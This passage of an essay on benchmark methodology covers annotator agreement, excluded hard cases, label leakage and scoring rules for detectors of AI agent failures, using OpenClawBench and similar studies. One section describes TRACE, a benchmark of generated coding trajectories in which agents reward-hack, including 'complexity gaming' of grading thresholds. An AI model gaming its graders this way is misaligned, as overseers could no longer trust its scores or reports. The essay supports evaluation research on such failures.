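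### Hard cases as coin flips

In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, gave a mathematical argument for keeping hard cases out of tests. Their model divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect flips a coin. Coin flips sometimes match, so some of the items on which annotators agree are hard too. If annotators disagree on d items, and p is the chance that they all agree on a hard one, the model implies that the number of hard items hidden among the agreements is about

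d × p / (1 − p).

Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 items into two equally common categories and disagree on 100. Here p is one half, so about 100 of the 900 agreements are also coin flips. Allowing for random variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit on coin flips at 13.8% of the agreements, with 95% confidence. Yet the annotators' kappa is 0.8, which most researchers would accept as good.

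With five annotators, p falls to one sixteenth. If they disagree on 340 of the 1,000 items, kappa is about 0.64, but only about 23 of the 660 agreed items are coin flips. The agreed part of a dataset can therefore be clean even when overall agreement looks poor.

Coin-flip labels make comparisons between detectors less reliable. If 125 of the 900 agreed labels are coin flips, two detectors that do equally well on the easy items could differ by up to 35 correct answers (3.9 percentage points) through luck. That is a cautious bound, and the usual normal approximation gives about 16.

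Labeling errors scattered evenly over the training data do fairly little harm. Hard cases are more dangerous because they probably cluster, so a detector can learn a pattern from their arbitrary labels and then misjudge easy cases that look similar. For example, if annotators usually chose "anomalous" when unsure about a placeholder file, a detector might start flagging every draft. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman call this hard case bias. More data reduces it for some learning methods, but they proved that it can persist in the voted perceptron, a popular algorithm, however large the dataset is.

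Their evidence for the coin-flip model comes from a project on metaphors, in which annotators reviewed their own labels after four to eight weeks and withdrew some of them. They call the model a simplification, and it does not fit the two OpenClawBench annotators well. Those two seem to have disagreed because they used different thresholds, not by chance, so the formula can't estimate how many doubtful runs remain among the 278 on which they agreed.

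Beigman Klebanov and Beigman want researchers to keep hard cases. Such cases show where a theory needs work, and they can be added to the test data once a better theory settles them. Until then they may have no true answer, whereas in medicine even the hardest diagnosis presumably has one. Unresolved trajectories include both kinds of case. Whether an agent opened the older spreadsheet has a true answer even if the log omits it, but whether assuming annual compounding is an anomaly depends on a rule that someone still has to write.

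### What the test loses

Excluding cases that people find hard will usually raise detectors' scores, because many of those cases are hard for detectors too. Qi and colleagues dropped 24 programming runs that had no agreed critical step. On the remaining 86, their own tool found the critical step 24% of the time, and the best of the ten other methods found it 17% of the time. It would be unfair to count the 24 dropped runs as misses, which would lower the tool's score to 19%, because those runs have no agreed answer.

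Some exclusions make a test harder. Yeh and colleagues removed runs with search timeouts, where they describe the faulty step as trivially identifiable, so the removal probably made their test harder. When they could not tell whether an agent's reasoning or an uninformative tool response was to blame, they discussed the run until they agreed and kept it. Excluding runs by cause rather than difficulty leaves the hard cases in the test.

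Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) removed some cases from TRACE, their benchmark for detecting reward hacking, but it is less clear what kind of cases these were. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. As described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, they built TRACE by having Claude Opus 4.5 generate coding trajectories, some with an exploit and some without. Three software engineers then reviewed the trajectories for realism and for the presence and type of any exploit.

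The engineers accepted about 81% of the samples. They rejected more of the subjective kinds, such as "complexity gaming", in which an agent shapes its code to pass a complexity threshold. The team removed the rejected samples, leaving 517 trajectories, 249 of them without an exploit. If the 81% covers everything the engineers saw, they rejected about 120.

Many of these rejections probably improved the benchmark, because a generated trajectory can be unrealistic or lack the exploit it was meant to contain. But an engineer might also reject a sample whose exploit was real but too subtle to be convincing. Deshpande and colleagues do not break the rejections down by reason. Before choosing samples for human review, they also ran an automatic check of how detectable each exploit was, which could have removed other subtle cases.

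GPT-5.2, the best model tested in January 2026, reached a detection score of 63%. Models had more trouble detecting exploits that depend on the meaning of the code than those visible in its form. If most of the rejected samples contained exploits that depend on meaning, including them would probably have lowered the score. Releasing the rejected samples in a separate file, with the engineers' reasons for rejecting them, would let others check this.

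### From 31,264 runs to 26,503

Most of the runs missing from the OpenClawBench release came from outside the review tier. Liu and colleagues split the accepted runs nine to one into training and test data, and 712 of the 866 unresolved runs stayed in the two source pools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then relabelled both pools, and the team released only the model's high-confidence labels.

| | Training | Test | In neither pool |
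|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the first round | 27,358 | 3,040 | 0 |
| Review tier | 640 | 72 | 154 |
| Total | 27,998 | 3,112 | 154 |
| Left out because the record was incomplete | not reported | 83 | – |
| Left out for lack of a high-confidence label | 4,141 | 383 | – |
| Released | 23,857 | 2,646 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 712 runs are in the release. The test set can contain at most 72 of them, less than 3% of its runs. But if the model labelled all 72 anomalous with high confidence, they would make up 18% of the 391 anomalous test runs.

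Whether this procedure follows the team's own rules depends on whether the second round of labeling counts as a review. The guidelines forbid using the first-round labels of unresolved runs as training or test targets, and the release complies by using the second-round labels. But the guidelines also keep these runs out of the default data until a later review gives them accepted labels, and the second round lacked the separate consistency check that labels had to pass in the first.

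A second reading by the same model is a weak form of review, especially for a run that entered the tier because its record was truncated. The second reading adds no evidence, so high confidence in such a case is more a reason for doubt than a sign that the case is resolved. The release therefore meets the narrower rule but arguably not the purpose of the broader one. Leaving out the 712 runs would have reduced the released data by at most 2.7%.

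The human labels can't show whether the filter removed the right runs, because Liu and colleagues drew the Gold-300 sample from the test set after filtering it. The silver labels' 93.3% agreement with people therefore applies only to runs the model was confident about. A random sample of 300 from all 3,029 scoreable test runs would have included about 38 of the 383 that the filter removed. If the model's best guess matched the human label on half of those 38, overall agreement would have been about 88%.

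Filtering may matter most for the rare failure types. The released test set has 12 runs labelled as premature external writes and 10 labelled as ignored errors, and the trained detector assigned the right type to none of them. If the filter removed ten other runs with ignored errors, the test set lost half of its examples of that type.

### One detector, two scores

Liu and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 12B on the silver labels and scored it against two sets of reference labels. The counts below follow from their published results.

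| Reference labels | Runs | Anomalous | Flagged by the detector | Correct flags | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 2,646 | 391 (14.8%) | 482 | 318 | 0.729 |
| Human (Gold-300) | 300 | 25 (8.3%) | 47 | 21 | 0.583 |

They warn that the two F1 scores are not directly comparable. The silver score measures how well the detector fits the model's labelling procedure, and the Gold-300 score measures how well it agrees with independent human judgement.

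F1 also depends on how common anomalies are. If the detector kept the recall and false-alarm rate it had on the silver test set, its F1 would be about 0.62 on a sample with 25 anomalies in 300 runs. The lower share of anomalies therefore accounts for most of the drop from 0.729 to 0.583. Anomalies are rarer in Gold-300 because people rejected 20 of the 45 silver anomalies there, not just because of chance in sampling.

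The silver labels have an F1 of 0.714 when scored against the human labels. A detector that reproduced the silver labels perfectly would therefore score 1.0 on the silver test set and 0.714 on Gold-300. To score higher on Gold-300, it would have to disagree with some of the silver labels it was trained on.

The choice of reference labels can also change which detector looks best. On the silver test set, the trained detector beats GPT-5.4, which had only brief instructions, by 0.302. On Gold-300, the trained detector leads GPT-5.4 by only 0.026 when GPT-5.4 has the written guide. Gemma 4 31B, which had the guide but no training on the silver labels, scores higher than both on Gold-300, at 0.750. This order is uncertain because Gold-300 has only 25 anomalous runs. The 95% interval is 0.441 to 0.712 for the trained detector and 0.604 to 0.862 for Gemma 4 31B.

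### Leakage from review into the test

Leakage occurs when information from held-out test cases reaches the design of whatever is being tested. Unresolved cases make leakage easy because teams keep them partly to improve the label set.

Suppose a team reads the 72 unresolved test runs in OpenClawBench and finds 15 in which the agent disclosed private information. It adds a sixth failure type, writes a definition that covers all 15, and reports that a detector using the new definition finds 14 of them. Adding the type is sensible, but the team wrote the definition to fit those runs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognise disclosure in new ones.

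Some leakage has probably affected OpenClawBench's scores. Liu and colleagues compared training schedules and saved versions of their detector partly by F1 on the silver test set, and they acknowledge that this may make the 0.729 score optimistic. Gold-300 is not a fully independent check because its runs come from the same test set.

The written guide may have a similar problem. If the team wrote some of its rules after reading the disputed Gold-300 runs, the models that received the guide had help with the cases used to score them. Part of GPT-5.4's improvement with the guide could come from this help, and measuring how much would require a new set of human-labelled runs.

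Leakage can also happen through shared tasks. Six agent models worked from the same pool of tasks, and Liu and colleagues do not report keeping all runs of a task on the same side of the split. The training data may therefore include other runs of tasks that appear in the test set. When they removed all GPT-OSS-20B runs from training, the detector's F1 on that agent's test runs fell only from 0.793 to 0.767. This is encouraging for unfamiliar agents, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle unfamiliar tasks.

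### Fixed rules and sealed runs

Finalizing the labeling rules before the test begins is one way to prevent leakage. Li, Li and Cheng (2026) did this in *Canonical Procedural Actions* for a scheme that labels customer-service agents' actions, such as asking for identification or presenting options. The scheme doesn't label failures, but the same procedure would work for failure types.

They developed 24 labels over five rounds, each with 32 new runs, and could revise the definitions after every round. Before the sixth round, they finalized the label list, instructions, record format, scoring method and the next batch of 32 runs. Two separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 then labelled that batch without seeing each other's answers, and their labels overlapped by 98.2%.

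After the sixth round, Li and colleagues applied the fixed list to 244 further runs. The model abstained five times and proposed a new label three times. The researchers kept these eight records for a future version and left the current list unchanged. A review tier can likewise collect problems during a test for the next version without changing the current one.

Li and colleagues also set aside 20 runs at the start, and nobody opened them or used them to decide anything about the labels. These runs remain available for testing a later version, though the team advises first checking that they are still unexposed.

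The labels may well need revising. One of the 24 covers several kinds of request to a customer, from asking for a missing value to asking for final permission to make a change. Both sessions noted that it was broad, although they agreed on every use of it. Li and colleagues suggest testing a version that splits it into four. They point out that a team that revises its labels after studying disagreements in one test needs a new sample for the next.

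Twenty runs are too few to test rare labels. Even in the 32 runs of the sixth round, three labels appeared only once per session and another never appeared. Held-out runs can also repeat tasks from development. Of the 26 tasks in the sixth batch, 16 had already occurred in the development rounds through other runs, so the 98.2% overlap may partly reflect familiar tasks. The overlap also measures consistency rather than correctness, and merging all 24 labels into one would have raised it to 98.6%.

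Liu and colleagues could use a similar arrangement for their unresolved runs. They could use the 640 in the training set to revise the failure types and leave the 72 in the test set unread until the new guidelines are final. They would first need to move runs so that no task appears in both sets.

### Scoring the unresolved runs

A team can exclude unresolved runs from a test, score them separately, accept more than one answer for them, or let the detector abstain. The following invented test shows how this choice affects the score. The detector has to name the type of failure in each of 100 failed runs.

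- In 80 runs, reviewers agree on one type, and the detector names it in 72.
- In 12 runs, two types are equally defensible, and the detector names one of them in 9.
- In 8 runs, the decisive evidence is missing. The detector abstains on 3 of them and guesses on 5.

| Scoring rule | Runs scored | Counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all unresolved runs | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Accept either type where two fit | 92 | 81 | 88% |
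| Also count abstention as correct where evidence is missing | 100 | 84 | 84% |

**Excluding the runs** is the best choice for training unless the method can learn from uncertain labels. It is also reasonable in a test that compares detectors on settled cases, as long as the team publishes how many runs it excluded and why. The 90% misleads readers who take it as the accuracy to expect in use, where a fifth of the runs would be unresolved.

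**Reporting two scores** avoids that problem. The detector gets 90% on the settled runs and 60% on the 20 unresolved ones, where 9 acceptable types and 3 abstentions count as correct. The second score is much less precise because it rests on fewer runs, but it shows where the detector performs poorly. The first score can still be compared with results from tests that exclude unresolved runs.

**Accepting several answers** works well when there are many possible answers. In the 24 programming runs that Qi and colleagues dropped, a judge could get credit for naming any step an annotator had chosen. These runs are long, so a random guess would still rarely succeed. Accepting several answers works badly for a yes-or-no question, because if both "normal" and "anomalous" are accepted, every detector is marked correct. The reviewers should fix the acceptable answers before they see any detector's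 output, or they may be tempted to add a plausible answer they had not considered.

**Letting the detector abstain** most closely matches how a team would use it if people handle the cases it declines. The detectors in OpenClawBench could not abstain. If abstaining were not penalized, a detector could avoid every difficult run, so the test should report coverage and count the settled runs on which the detector gave no answer.

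An unresolved label does not always justify rewarding abstention, because the reviewers may simply have run out of time. A detector that finds the right answer in such a run should not lose a point for it. Abstention is clearly correct when the record cannot support an answer, as in the paired runs from which Zhu and Pu removed the decisive field. Hiding the decisive field in half of the settled runs, as in the experiment suggested for annotators, would test whether a detector abstains at the right times.
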